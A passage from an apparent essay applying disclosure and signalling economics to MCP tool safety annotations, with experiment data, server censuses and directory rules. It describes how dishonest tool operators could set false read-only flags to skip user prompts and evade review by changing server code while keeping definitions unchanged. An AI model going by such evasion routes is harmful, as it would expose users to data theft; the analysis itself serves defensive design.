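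Suppose every operator has evidence again, but showing it costs 0.1 on the same scale as the rating. An operator whose tool has safety x gets x − 0.1 by disclosing. If all tools below t are silent, their average safety is t/2, and this is what a silent operator gets. At the cut-off the two are equal:

t − 0.1 = t/2

This gives t = 0.2, so tools below 0.2 have no annotation and the host rates them at 0.1. A missing annotation is still clearly bad news, because every tool without one is in the bottom fifth, but it is less precise than in the example with five grades. In general the cut-off is twice the cost of disclosure, so at a cost of 0.5 nobody discloses.

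Silence is therefore more informative when evidence is easier to produce or shows more. Richarson's *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001) reports that Verrecchia later showed that the cut-off falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information harms the firm more.

The cost is the same for every tool in this model, but the benefit varies widely between real tools. Suppose, as before, that an operator earns one cent more from each call that runs without a prompt, and that a proper test of the tool costs 500 dollars. The test pays for itself after 50,000 calls. A popular tool might reach that number in a day, while a hobbyist's tool with 200 calls a month would need more than 20 years. If both are harmless and only the popular one comes with a test, the difference is due to the size of their audiences and isn't evidence about their safety.

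### How people respond to silence in an experiment

It is hard to tell from market data which condition has failed, because several usually fail at once. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) therefore uses a laboratory game that meets every condition except possibly the last, the receiver's scepticism. In each of 45 rounds, a computer gave one player, the sender, a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could report the number truthfully or say nothing, and the other player, the receiver, then guessed it. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the number, while senders earned more the higher the guess. The 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, earned $26.60 on average.

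The theory predicts that senders will report every number except perhaps 1, and that receivers will guess 1 when they see no report. The three groups differed in whether players learned the result after each round and whether they kept the same role throughout.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
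| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Receivers' average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unraveling was mostly complete but stopped at 2. Without feedback, receivers overrated silent senders by about half a point, so a sender with a 2 did slightly better by saying nothing. Senders seem to have understood this. Those in fixed roles estimated afterwards that receivers had guessed 2.27 on average, which was almost exactly right. But receivers underestimated how often senders had reported 2s and 3s. Individual receivers tended either to take full account of the senders' motives or to ignore them. The journal version, Jin, Luca and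 Martin (2021), therefore concludes that "many" receivers, rather than receivers in general, were not sceptical enough.

Receivers who got feedback after every round largely stopped overrating silent senders. They overrated them by 0.30 points in the first 15 rounds and by 0.03 in the last 15. With fixed roles and no feedback, the error was 0.51 points at the start and 0.59 at the end.

Two other remedies failed. Jin and colleagues showed some players how often senders had reported each number over the first 45 rounds, then had them play five more. Guesses about silent senders did not improve, and if anything rose. In another group, players made one more decision at ten times the usual stakes, and receivers' mistakes were about as large as before.

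People who approve tool calls rarely get the kind of feedback that worked. If a tool with a missing annotation copied a file to a stranger, the user would learn from it only after finding out about the copy and connecting it with the tool. The summary statistics failed, which suggests that publishing figures on missing annotations would also do little to make users more careful.

Software doesn't have to learn scepticism this way, because developers can build it in. MCP's defaults are sceptical, at least on paper. But the experiment also shows a risk in assuming the worst from the start, as the theory predicts receivers will. A receiver with no feedback who always guessed 1 would have been 0.7 or 0.8 points below the average undisclosed number, which is further off than the receivers' own guesses were. Assuming the worst is accurate only if nearly everyone with something better to disclose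 has disclosed it.

### What two censuses found

Servers are still far from that point. The table compares Afsar's random sample of 400 local servers with Trofimov and Novikov's census of remote ones. Afsar tried to start each server only once, without repairs or credentials. The last column excludes one publisher that supplies 45.0% of the remote tools through 1,274 separate servers.

| | Afsar, local servers | Trofimov and Novikov, remote servers | The same, without the largest publisher |
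|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that returned tools | 194 | 4,838 | 3,564 |
| Tools | 2,766 | 98,291 | 54,064 |
| Tools with no annotation | 58.8% | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Tools with all four hints | not reported | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Tools declared destructive | not reported | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Both samples have gaps. More than a third of Afsar's 400 servers failed to start, and another 13.3% needed credentials. Tools that need credentials are often the ones that can access someone's account, so the sample may be missing many of the tools whose labels matter most. Trofimov and Novikov got no tools from nearly half of the remote servers they tried, mostly because the connection failed.

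If every tool with a missing annotation were of the worst type, as the unraveling model implies, roughly half of all tools would be of that type. In their code audit, Yao and colleagues found that about 21% of tools were destructive. At that rate, even if every destructive tool in Afsar's sample lacked an annotation, nearly two-thirds of the tools without one would be harmless.

The pattern within servers is even harder to explain as strategic silence. An operator that wanted to hide its bad tools would annotate the good ones and leave the others blank. Afsar found 72 servers that annotate every tool, 122 that annotate none, and none that annotate only some. Servers with only one tool can't be mixed, and an earlier, unreleased run found four mixed servers out of 214, which Afsar could not explain. Still, mixed servers are rare, with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 1.5%. So a missing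 annotation mostly reflects the habits of whoever wrote the server and carries little information about the particular tool.

### Why so many tools are silent

One possible explanation is that labelling brings almost no benefit, since most open-source hosts ignore the labels. In Verrecchia's model, even a few minutes' work is enough to deter disclosure when the benefit is close to zero. This could explain the unlabelled servers, but it doesn't explain why 72 servers are fully labelled when their developers had just as little to gain.

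Ignorance explains the split better. A developer who has never heard of annotations will leave them off every tool, while one who knows about them can annotate every tool in an afternoon. The specification's own sample tools carry none of the four hints, so anyone who learns by copying them will not come across the fields. Developers of reference servers presumably know the specification well, and when Afsar ran the same program on a hand-picked set of reference servers and popular community servers, only 41.5% of the tools lacked annotations.

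Templates account for much of the existing labelling. In Trofimov and Novikov's data, the most common set of values (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools but only 7.3% without the largest publisher. Many other fields are redundant. About half of all tools have a value for `destructiveHint` even though they are also marked read-only, which makes the field meaningless. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the presence of a field is little evidence that anyone chose its value. But the rest of the registry isn't all boilerplate, since 76.7% of servers with several tools and at least one hint use more than one combination of values.

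I think ignorance and templates explain most of the pattern, and that the lack of a reward explains why it persists. None of these causes has much to do with whether a tool is dangerous, so a missing annotation should change the host's estimate only a little. As a rough check, the rates used earlier to estimate r show that between 5% and 11% of harmful tools carried a safe claim, compared with 17% to 38% of harmless ones (leaving out the largest publisher). In the running example, the absence of a safe claim would then raise the chance of harm from 10% to between 11% and 15%. That range covers tools declared destructive as well as those with no annotation, so the figure for a missing annotation alone is probably lower.

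This hardly matters in the running example, because the host should prompt at 10% anyway. MCP's default is right there, though not because silent tools are the worst ones. It is wrong when the stakes are low. Suppose that 3% of tools are harmful and that an unapproved harmful call is only 20 times as bad as a prompt. The host should then prompt only if the chance of harm is above 5%. Silence raises that chance to at most about 4.5%, so the host should let the call run, but under the default it would prompt. A better rule for code is to treat a missing annotation as missing information and decide from q and H, perhaps after adjusting q slightly upward.

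The default may also help explain why so few tools are declared destructive. If the 21% from Yao and colleagues' audit held for the remote servers too, at most about one destructive tool in seven would carry the label. A developer whose tool deletes records can set `destructiveHint` to true or leave it out, and a host that follows the specification must treat the tool the same either way. The developer therefore has no practical reason to admit that the tool is destructive, even though admissions are the only kind of annotation a host can trust from a server it doesn't know.

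### A pessimistic default rewards false claims too

In the unraveling model, treating silence harshly is useful because it pushes operators to disclose, and only operators of good tools have anything good to disclose. This works only if nobody can make a false claim. MCP annotations are cheap talk, so they don't meet that condition at all.

If operators in the five-grade example could claim any grade without proof, all of them would claim grade 5 to avoid the penalty for silence. By the logic of Mittal's theorem, the host would then learn nothing from the claims.

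Harsher treatment of silence also makes lying more attractive. An operator who falsely claims that a grade 1 tool is grade 5, and is believed, gains two grades if the host rates silent tools at 3 but four if it rates them at 1. In the running example, suppose a host prompts for every tool except those claimed to be safe. An operator whose tool gets 10,000 calls then earns an extra 100 dollars by setting the flag, whether or not the tool is harmless. Some operators of harmful tools will decline the money because they fear an accident or dislike lying, but the default gives them no additional reason to do so.

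Grossman argued that if backing up a true claim costs nothing, buyers will assume an unsupported claim is false, so a seller who makes one might as well have said nothing. MCP currently gives honest developers no standard way to back up a flag, so hosts can't yet use this reasoning to treat an unsupported `readOnlyHint: true` like an empty field. If there were an easy way to back up flags, hosts could start to count missing support against the operator.

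A campaign to get every server to fill in its annotations would therefore have mixed results. Honest developers who had never heard of the fields would add useful information. But if hosts also rewarded the flag, some developers would make false claims, and a developer in a hurry might apply one reassuring template to every tool. The share of tools with annotations, which is easy to measure, could approach 100% while r moved towards 1.

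### What would count as hard evidence

Hard evidence is a message that a sender can produce only if it is true. Wu's example is a professional certificate, which a worker can show only after training and passing the exams. A message about a tool's safety is hard evidence only if the operator of a harmful tool could not produce it. Such an operator could easily set a flag, write a longer description, put a badge on a web page or write its own test report. It could also sign the tool as its publisher.

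Source code can serve as evidence of what a tool does if something ties it to the program that is running. Publishing the code proves little by itself, since the operator may be running something else. With a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the published code gets the same file, byte for byte. A host about to start a local server can compute the file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte does) and compare it with the hash that independent builders obtained. If the two match, the host will be running the published code.

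Somebody still has to read that code. A language model can do much of this work, as Shi and colleagues' program for comparing descriptions with code shows, but the program missed some mismatches. And if the code passes the user's data to a service on another machine, a reader can tell only that the data leaves the server.

Remote servers are harder to check because the host never has the file. Some processors can sign a record of the program they have loaded, which would let a remote operator prove what it is running, but the operator has to set this up. Remote servers also make up the larger part of the registry. According to Afsar, 49.7% of the 24,135 servers listed on 22 August 2026 were available only remotely, up from 42.6% of a smaller total 39 days earlier. Just under half offered a package that users could install. A host that accepted only evidence about installable files would therefore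 be in a position close to the example in which only half of operators have evidence. It shouldn't assume the worst about the other half, though it may still need to prompt the user about them.

A test record can be used in place of source code when the code is unavailable. It would identify the exact version of the tool, describe the accounts or files it started with, list the calls, and record what changed. Above all, it must let others rerun the test. Afsar's study is a good model because it publishes the random seed, a hash of the list from which the servers were drawn, and the outcome for each of the 400 servers, so readers can recount the results instead of trusting them. For a remote tool, an outside tester would have to run the calls on test accounts, since the operator could otherwise invent the outcomes.

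Tests show only how a tool behaved on the inputs tried. If 300 randomly chosen calls change nothing, the share of ordinary calls that change something is probably below 1%. This is weak evidence that the tool isn't malicious, because a malicious tool could behave well until a certain date or until it recognised a real customer.

Imperfect test records can still be useful. Suppose that, in the running example, 720 of the 900 harmless tools come with a record that they change nothing, and that 3 of the 100 harmful tools pass the same tests. Then r is 0.0375, which is below the limit of 0.045, and the chance of harm for a tool with a record is 0.4%, so the host can skip the prompt. A missing record is now informative too. Of the 277 tools without a record, 97 are harmful, so the chance of harm for a tool without one rises from 10% to 35%.

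Limited permissions can be the easiest evidence to obtain. Suppose a server needs access to the user's database and asks only for a login that the database restricts to reading. The tool then can't change that database whatever its code does, and the host can check the restriction itself. An operator who planned to delete records could not do so with that login. But the restriction covers only what the database controls, so the tool could still send the data it reads to someone else.

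Evidence that answers only part of the question can make ordinary claims more believable. In one of Wu's examples, a job applicant has a one in two chance of being unskilled, and is otherwise equally likely to be a financial analyst or an accountant. The firm gains 1 from the right placement and loses 2 from any wrong one. It rejects an applicant who only names a preferred department, because an unskilled applicant could do the same. It also rejects one who only shows a degree, which proves skill but not the field, because a random placement loses money on average. An applicant who does both can sometimes get hired. The degree rules out the unskilled, and the applicant's and the firm's interests in choosing the department are close enough for the stated preference to carry some information.

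If a sandbox confines a note-taking tool to a single folder and blocks its network access, the server's operator can no longer steal anything. The main remaining risk is that the tool might overwrite a note by accident. Most operators would want a prompt before that happened, so the host has better reason to believe `destructiveHint: false` than it would without the sandbox.

All of this evidence applies to one version of a tool. After earning an exemption from prompts, an operator could replace the program and keep displaying the old record. For a local server, the host can recompute the hash at every launch and treat a changed file as a tool with no evidence. For a remote server without a signed record of the running program, the host can't detect the change, so an earlier test shows only how the tool behaved when it was tested.

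## Which penalties make false claims unprofitable

A host can seldom get hard evidence about the code that a remote server is running today, so it often has only the operator's word. That word is worth more if operators expect to lose by lying. Suppose a harmful tool gets 1,000 calls, each worth one cent more to its operator without a prompt, as before. A false `readOnlyHint: true` then brings in 10 dollars, the gain g. With probability d somebody detects the lie, and the operator loses the gain and pays a penalty F. The lie earns (1 − d)g − dF on average, and an honest label earns nothing extra, so the lie doesn't pay if

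d ≥ g / (g + F)

With g = 10 and F = 100, d must reach 10/110, or 9.1%. A penalty of 1,000 dollars would bring that down to 1%, and a penalty of 10 dollars would raise it to 50%. If the directory merely corrects the flag, F is zero and the lie pays unless detection is certain. (If the operator keeps what it earned before detection, the condition becomes d ≥ g/F, here 10%.)

The formula includes the operator's gain but not the user's loss. In the running example, an unapproved call to a harmful tool costs the user 20 dollars on average, so these 1,000 calls cost users 20,000 dollars and earn the operator 10 dollars. A penalty much smaller than the damage can deter such an operator. A thief is harder to deter, because the thief gains most of what the user loses.

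A flat penalty also suits only one size of tool. For a tool with 100,000 calls, the gain from a false claim is 1,000 dollars, and a penalty of 100 dollars would deter the claim only if d were above 91%. Setting F at ten times the gain keeps the required d at 9.1% for every tool. A directory could do this if it knew how many calls each tool gets.

### Moderate penalties and inflated claims

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies lying that has a cost, but not one high enough to stop it. The cost could come from random audits with fines, the work of faking data, or a dislike of lying. The paper starts from the Crawford-Sobel model, in which an operator with bias b knows its tool's safety x, and adds a cost of k(m − x)² for claiming a safety of m. The cost grows with the size of the lie, and a higher k makes any given lie more costly.

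A very small lie still costs almost nothing, so operators exaggerate and the host learns to discount their claims, as it does when claims are free. An operator that then told the truth would get a lower rating than its tool deserved, so operators have to exaggerate just to get the right one. Claims settle where the benefit of a slightly higher rating equals the cost of the slightly bigger lie needed to get it:

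m′ = b / [k(m − x)]

Here m′ is how fast the claim rises as tools get safer. The operator of the worst tool tells the truth. As tools get safer, claims rise faster than safety does, so they approach the top of the scale while actual safety is still well below it. Operators of the safest tools then can't distinguish themselves by claiming more, so they all claim 1.

The table applies Kartik's formulas to b = 0.25, the bias at which a free claim tells the host nothing.

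| Cost of lying (k) | Tools whose claims reveal their safety | Claim just below the cut-off | Host's rating for a claim of 1 | Host's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 0.05 | below 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.068 |
| 0.25 | below 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.032 |
| 1 | below 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.003 |

At k = 1, the operator of a tool with a safety of 0.40 claims 0.63, and a host that knows the pattern correctly infers 0.40. Operators still incur the penalty for exaggerating, even though the host isn't fooled. If the harmful tenth of tools has the lowest safety values, k = 0.08 is enough to keep all their operators from claiming 1. So a penalty far too weak to make operators report safety accurately can still make a claim of 1 a useful sign that a tool isn't among the least safe.

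This works only where operators can exaggerate by degrees, as with a reliability figure or a free-text description. A flag like `readOnlyHint` has only two values, so an operator can't use it to overstate a tool's safety slightly. The simple condition on d is therefore the better guide for flags.

Kartik also lets operators stay silent without penalty. If the host responds to silence by assuming the worst, no operator has a reason to stay silent, and the outcome depends on k, the size of the penalty for lying. When k is close to zero, every operator makes the highest claim and the host learns nothing, as in cheap talk. As k grows without limit, claims approach the truth and the host learns everything, as in voluntary disclosure. A penalty therefore moves tool annotations from cheap talk toward disclosure.

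Whoever sets a penalty must also decide what it punishes. In Kartik's model, the sender is penalized for a statement that is literally false. Eilat and Neeman (2023) instead penalize deception, the gap between what the receiver ends up believing and the truth. They point out that a sender can't deceive a receiver who never believed the message. The two rules can give different results for tools. An accurate read-only flag on a tool that passes mail to a stranger may mislead the user without containing a lie. And an operator accused of deception could answer that hosts are supposed to distrust flags under MCP, so no careful host relied on them. It is simpler for a directory to punish any flag that doesn't match the tool's behavior.

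### Credentials that cost more to fake

Mittal's first theorem showed that free advertisements can't separate reliable providers from unreliable ones if all of them want the better rating. Mittal's second theorem adds a credential, such as a pass in a test that somebody else runs. A reliable provider pays c_H to get it, and an unreliable one pays c_H + c, because faking competence takes extra work. The better rating is worth g to either. The credential separates the two kinds of provider exactly when

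c_H ≤ g and c_H + c > g

A credential separates reliable providers from unreliable ones when the better rating it brings is worth more than a reliable provider pays to earn it and less than an unreliable one pays to fake it. Suppose the rating is worth $10. A test that costs a reliable provider $4 and an unreliable one $12 separates them. If faking costs only $8, both get the credential. If the test costs a reliable provider $11, neither does. This is the problem for a hobbyist whose harmless tool gets 200 calls a month, since the test costs more than the rating is worth.

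A penalty can serve as the extra cost. A liar who is caught with probability d loses d(g + F) on average, including the forfeited gain g. If honest operators lose nothing, Mittal's condition becomes d(g + F) > g, the condition derived above.

The theorem shows that separation is possible, but other outcomes are possible too. If hosts assume that a provider without a credential is average and don't reward the credential, nobody will get one. Mittal rules this out with a standard refinement, under which a host that sees an unexpected credential should ask who could have profited from getting it. Only a reliable provider could. Under separation, a provider also profits from making an unreliable tool reliable if the improvement costs less than g − c_H. This reverses the collapse in quality that free advertising causes.

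Mittal illustrates the theorem with a small simulation. Each provider decides whether to invest in reliability, at its own cost, and what to advertise, then revises both choices over many rounds. Mittal set the success rates at 55% for unreliable providers and 92% for reliable ones, so g is 0.37. When advertising was free, the success rate that callers experienced fell to about 55% within a few rounds, and almost no providers invested. When faking cost 1.5 times the gain, the success rate stayed near 92% and 58% of providers invested, as the theory predicts. When Mittal varied the cost of faking, the market switched between these two outcomes at the point where that cost equalled the gain.

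The simulation used no language model or real tool, and it assumes that callers can check answers. It therefore confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about how large a penalty MCP needs. The flip is sharp because every provider in the simulation has the same g. Real operators' gains vary widely, so raising the penalty would deter them a few at a time.

### What a good record is worth

An operator that plans to stay in business risks its future income as well as any fine. Suppose hosts trust an operator until someone detects a lie, and this trust is worth v a month. A false claim adds g in the month the operator makes it. With probability d, someone detects the claim, and the operator keeps that month's income but loses v in every later month. Let δ be the weight the operator puts on next month's income relative to this month's, which reflects both impatience and the chance that the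 tool will fall out of use.

1. From next month on, trust is worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ).
2. A lie puts this sum at risk with probability d, so its expected cost is d × δv/(1 − δ).
3. Honesty pays if that cost is at least g, which gives

d ≥ g(1 − δ) / (δv)

With δ = 0.95, v = 10 and g = 20, the operator's future is worth $190, so d must be at least 20/190, or 10.5%, to make lying unprofitable. This minimum is the same whether the operator lies once or every month.

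The share of lies that must be detected to deter lying rises from 2% when δ is 0.99 to 50% when δ is 0.8. When δ is below two-thirds, even catching every lie doesn't deter lying, because the future is worth less to the operator than one month's gain from lying. An operator that expects to abandon its tool after the summer has a δ this low.

The host itself creates part of v. If it prompts users whether or not it trusts a server, an operator loses nothing when the host stops trusting its server. Exempting trusted servers from prompts tempts operators to lie, but it also gives honest operators a benefit they would lose if they were caught lying.

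A single large theft is harder to deter. Suppose the same operator could once copy a customer's files and sell them for 1,000 dollars. Its future earnings from trusted status are still worth only 190 dollars, so it would steal even if it were certain to be detected afterwards. At a detection rate of 10.5%, stopping it would take an additional fine of more than 9,300 dollars, and the thief may be impossible to find. Detection before the theft is more useful because the operator also loses the 1,000 dollars, but the detection rate would still have to reach 84%. The size of the operator's business matters more. A firm that earns 10,000 dollars a month from trusted status has 190,000 dollars at stake, so detecting about one theft in 190 is enough.

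A dishonest server can build a good record in order to exploit it later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a partner with uncertain motives. The partner becomes credible by being accurate and useful over time, which can support long relationships without binding contracts. In some situations, though, the partner gains by exploiting that credibility. Suppose users connect more accounts to a tool as its record grows, so that a theft is worth 50 dollars for each month of good behavior. With the same δ and v, a patient thief would behave perfectly for 23 months and then steal 1,150 dollars.

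Two years without a complaint are therefore much better evidence that an operator is careful than that it intends to stay honest. A host can limit the damage by limiting what the server can access. If the server can never reach anything worth more than its future income, it never profits from abusing the host's trust.

### Operators who can return under a new name

All of this assumes that an operator has only one identity to lose. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models what happens when people can replace their identities for free. In each round, random pairs of players play a prisoner's dilemma. Both score 1 if they cooperate, but if one cheats a cooperating partner, the cheater scores 2 and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see the full history of every pseudonym. After each round, some players leave and new ones replace them.

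If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who recently cheated, and nobody has a reason to cheat. But when players can change names for free, a cheat can return as a newcomer. Players could deter this by all refusing to cooperate as soon as anyone cheats, but then one malicious player or one accident would end cooperation for the whole community. Friedman and Resnick prove that, once a few players are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no arrangement does much better than one in which newcomers accept bad treatment for a while.

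A host could impose such dues by prompting for every call to a new server during a probation period. An operator that lies and starts again would then lose v only during the probation. The table uses the same figures as before (g = 20, v = 10, δ = 0.95).

| Probation for a new identity | What starting again costs | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | no rate is enough |
| 3 months | 27 | 74% |
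| 12 months | 87 | 23% |
| 24 months | 135 | 15% |
| Operator can't get a new identity | 190 | 10.5% |

Honest newcomers also lose the amount in the middle column. A year of probation takes away nearly half of what a new tool would otherwise earn from trust, so some good tools won't be worth publishing.

Friedman and Resnick suggest a certificate that each person can get only once per community and that doesn't reveal who the person is. Nobody could then get a replacement, so newcomers would deserve trust from the start. The issuer must still check that each applicant is a different person, and a company may be able to get a second certificate by setting up another company.

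Another option is a deposit that the operator pays on joining, gets back on leaving, and forfeits if somebody proves it made a false claim. This works even when new names are free, because a liar who is caught has to pay again to return. If the chance d that a lie is proved is 10% and the lie gains 20 dollars, the deposit must be at least 200 dollars. At 5% interest, tying up that money costs an honest operator 10 dollars a year. If auditors wrongly condemn one honest operator in a hundred each year, that adds an expected 2 dollars. An operator earning 10 dollars a month from trust can afford this, but the author of a free tool with no income probably won't pay. Friedman and Resnick raise the same objection to entry fees, which let a community trust newcomers but exclude people who would gain little from joining.

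Deterring the theft of 1,000 dollars would take a deposit of 10,000 dollars, which would cost the operator 500 dollars a year in interest alone. That is more than four times what the small operator earns from trust, so the deposit would drive it out even if it was honest. Deposits suit servers that handle payroll better than servers that convert units, and a directory could set the amount according to what a tool can access.

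Somebody must also decide when an operator forfeits its deposit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes systems that automate this decision for computations. A participant puts down collateral and posts a result, and others have a limited time to dispute it. If two participants disagree, a program compares their records at the halfway point, then keeps halving the disputed part until it finds the one instruction on which they differ. The program runs that instruction itself, and the party that was wrong pays.

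The method needs a computation that everybody can repeat on the same inputs, so it could check a claim about what a program does to a test file. A person would have to weigh the evidence for a claim about what a remote server did with a customer's records, because others can't repeat that event. It would be better to pay forfeited money to the users who suffered the loss, because a directory that kept it would have a reason to find against operators.

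### Operators whom no penalty deters

Some operators will lie under any realistic penalty, because they stand to gain too much or because nobody can find them. Suppose 3 of the 100 harmful tools in the running example belong to such operators. Even if every harmless tool makes a safe claim, the false-safe ratio r cannot fall below 0.03. The limit is 0.045, so at most one of the other 97 harmful tools may make a safe claim, dishonestly or by mistake.

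Penalties also tend to raise the average harm of a false claim, because they deter the liars with the least to gain, and those who remain tend to be the most dangerous. Suppose an unapproved call is as bad as 2,000 prompts when the tool belongs to one of the three thieves, and as bad as 200 when the harm is accidental. At first, 31 of the 100 harmful tools make a safe claim, including all three thieves' tools, alongside all 900 harmless ones. Skipping the prompt for a tool with a safe claim is then as bad as 12.5 prompts on average. If a penalty deters everyone except the thieves, false claims fall by 90%, but the average harm from skipping only falls to 6.6 prompts. That is still more than the one prompt saved, so the host should still prompt.

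A directory that reported only the fall in false claims would make the penalty look far more effective than it was. The remaining risk comes from tools with access to something worth stealing. Sandboxes and logins with limited permissions can lower that risk because they reduce both what a tool can steal and the damage it can do.

### When penalties silence careful authors

A penalty for every wrong label also falls on authors who made a mistake. Let e be the chance that an honest author's safe claim is wrong. Making the claim gains g and risks an average loss of e × d × (g + F), so the author makes it only if

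e × d × (g + F) ≤ g

Suppose d is 10% and the author gains 10 dollars from fewer prompts. A penalty of 90 dollars is just enough to deter a deliberate lie. The same penalty reduces an honest author's expected gain by 10e dollars, which is at most 10, so it won't stop honest authors from making claims. The risk of a mistake becomes a reason to say nothing when the penalty is much larger than the amount needed to deter the author from lying.

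This is likely to happen when the same penalty applies to every author. Deterring a gain of 1,000 dollars at the same detection rate requires a penalty of 9,000 dollars. The author with 10 dollars to gain would then make a safe claim only if the chance of a mistake were below 1.1%. Shi and colleagues found mismatches in about one in nine of the tool descriptions they checked. Most of these had nothing to do with safety, but many authors still could not be confident that their own error rate was ten times lower. They would leave the flag out or mark every tool as destructive.

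A harsher penalty can stop authors of harmless tools from claiming that their tools are safe, which leaves the host with more prompts and less reason to believe the remaining claims. If half of these authors stop while the three thieves continue, r rises from 0.03 to 0.06 and crosses the limit.

Penalties that grow with the gain from a false claim avoid much of this. Letting servers correct a first mistake without penalty also helps, but it lets every new identity lie once without penalty, so it is safe only where identities are hard to replace. A directory can also reserve its harshest penalty for concealment, such as code that behaves differently when it detects a reviewer, because such code is hard to write by accident.

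### What the OpenAI and Anthropic directories require

OpenAI and Anthropic both make hosts and run directories of MCP servers, and both require annotations for listing. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require every tool to set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` explicitly to true or false. Publishers must first verify a personal or business identity. Anthropic's checklist requires every tool to have a title and either `readOnlyHint: true` or `destructiveHint: true`, whichever applies. A tool that mixes reading and writing fails review, so its author has to split it.

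Precise definitions reduce honest mistakes, and OpenAI's are more precise than MCP's. OpenAI counts sending an email as a write, and as destructive if the send is irreversible, a case that MCP's wording leaves open. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's directories have somewhat different rules. OpenAI accepts `destructiveHint: false` for a tool that only adds data without irreversible effects. Anthropic asks for `destructiveHint: true` on tools that "modify or delete data", which seems to include a tool that adds a row to a spreadsheet. An author who lists the same server in both directories could therefore break a rule while describing every tool accurately.

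| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the flags affect | The host's safeguards | Read-only tools can run without confirmation for each call, and destructive tools always prompt |
| Check before listing | Automated scans or manual review | Automated scan, with a functional test of each tool only for "Verified" listings |
| Check after listing | Periodic comparison of tool definitions, and user reports | Ongoing reviews |
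| Sanction | Rejection, restriction or removal, with an appeal | Rejection or removal |
| Fine or deposit | None in the published rules | None in the published rules |

The main penalty in both directories is losing the listing. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) forbid developers from misrepresenting or hiding what an app does when they submit it, and allow OpenAI to remove an app at any time for any reason. Anthropic's directory terms let Anthropic do the same and require developers to warrant the accuracy of the information they supply. Both sets of terms also make the developer cover claims that third parties bring against the company over the software, which could add to F after a serious accident. OpenAI reserves the right to introduce fees for submission or publication, but these would not penalize lying because every developer would pay them.

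In the repeated model, an operator that is removed loses its future income from the listing. This is a strong penalty for a business with many paying users, especially in OpenAI's directory, where identity verification makes it harder for a removed operator to return. It is almost no penalty for someone who publishes a free tool to steal data once.

The checks have gaps that a dishonest operator could use. Anthropic lists most servers as "Community" connectors after an automatic scan, and their tools run the same way as Verified connectors' tools. A read-only flag can therefore exempt a tool from prompts before any reviewer has run it. OpenAI regularly fetches each server's tool definitions and holds back changed ones until they pass automated checks, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. But it compares only the definitions, so it misses changes to the server's code when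 the operator leaves the flags alone.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published rules name a tool that lost its listing over a false annotation. The documented penalties are rejections before listing, many of them over missing or disputed annotations. Anthropic attributes 30% of its rejections to missing annotations. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer reports being rejected because annotations "do not appear to match the tool's behavior" and asks which hints are required. Another developer, in *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, reports a fourth rejection of the same app, with a wait of one to two weeks each time and no indication of which annotation was wrong.

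Delays like these also penalize developers who are trying to comply, while a thief with a working tool and a plausible annotation may pass on the first attempt. OpenAI has since stopped requiring developers to justify each annotation in writing, though its review page still describes the justifications. It also lets developers appeal when its automated review flags an annotation. With little effort, a directory could spare careful developers the guesswork by naming the tool and annotation at fault in every rejection.

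Publishing removals would also help deter false claims. An operator deciding whether to lie has to guess d from what has happened to others. If a directory removes tools for false flags but never reports the removals, it protects its users from those tools but does little to discourage other operators from lying.

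## How many claims to audit, and which

A directory's penalties deter nobody unless it finds some of the false claims. The chance of detection, d, depends on how many claims somebody audits and how good the audits are. If a is the share of safe claims audited and s is the chance that an audit of a false claim exposes it, then

d = a × s

In the earlier example, with a gain of $10 and a penalty of $100, d has to be at least 9.1%. If audits expose four false claims in five, s is 0.8 and the directory has to audit 9.1% / 0.8, or 11.4%, of claims that a tool is safe. If all 900 harmless tools in the running example claim to be safe, that comes to a little over 100 audits.

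Busier tools need more audits, because the operator gains from every call. The table keeps the penalty at 100 dollars.

| Calls to the tool | Gain from a false claim | Detection rate needed | Share of claims to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | $10 | 9.1% | 11.4% |
| 10,000 | $100 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | 90.9% | no share is enough |

Auditing every claim detects only 80% of lies, so for the busiest tool the directory would also have to raise the penalty to at least 250 dollars.

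Busy tools deserve more audits because more is at stake, not because they are worse. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses and found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of findings. Servers that kept their name while their description or address changed had about three times the odds of a serious finding. A directory could audit these servers more often, as long as every other safe claim keeps some chance of an audit, because an operator who knows that nobody will check can lie freely.

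### Audit the claims that earn a favour

Theories of costly verification explain why a directory can usually accept admissions without checking them. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied two people who agree in advance to share a risk. Only one of them sees how much he has earned, and proving it to the other costs something. If checks can't be random, the best contract has him pay a fixed sum without a check unless his earnings fall below some level, in which case he is checked and pays less. A bond works this way, since the firm pays what it promised without opening its books, and investors examine them only if it declares bankruptcy.

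Audits target the reports that bring relief, because nobody gains by falsely reporting a good year. For tools, claiming to be safe avoids prompts, while admitting a risk brings no benefit, so the claims to audit are those of safety.

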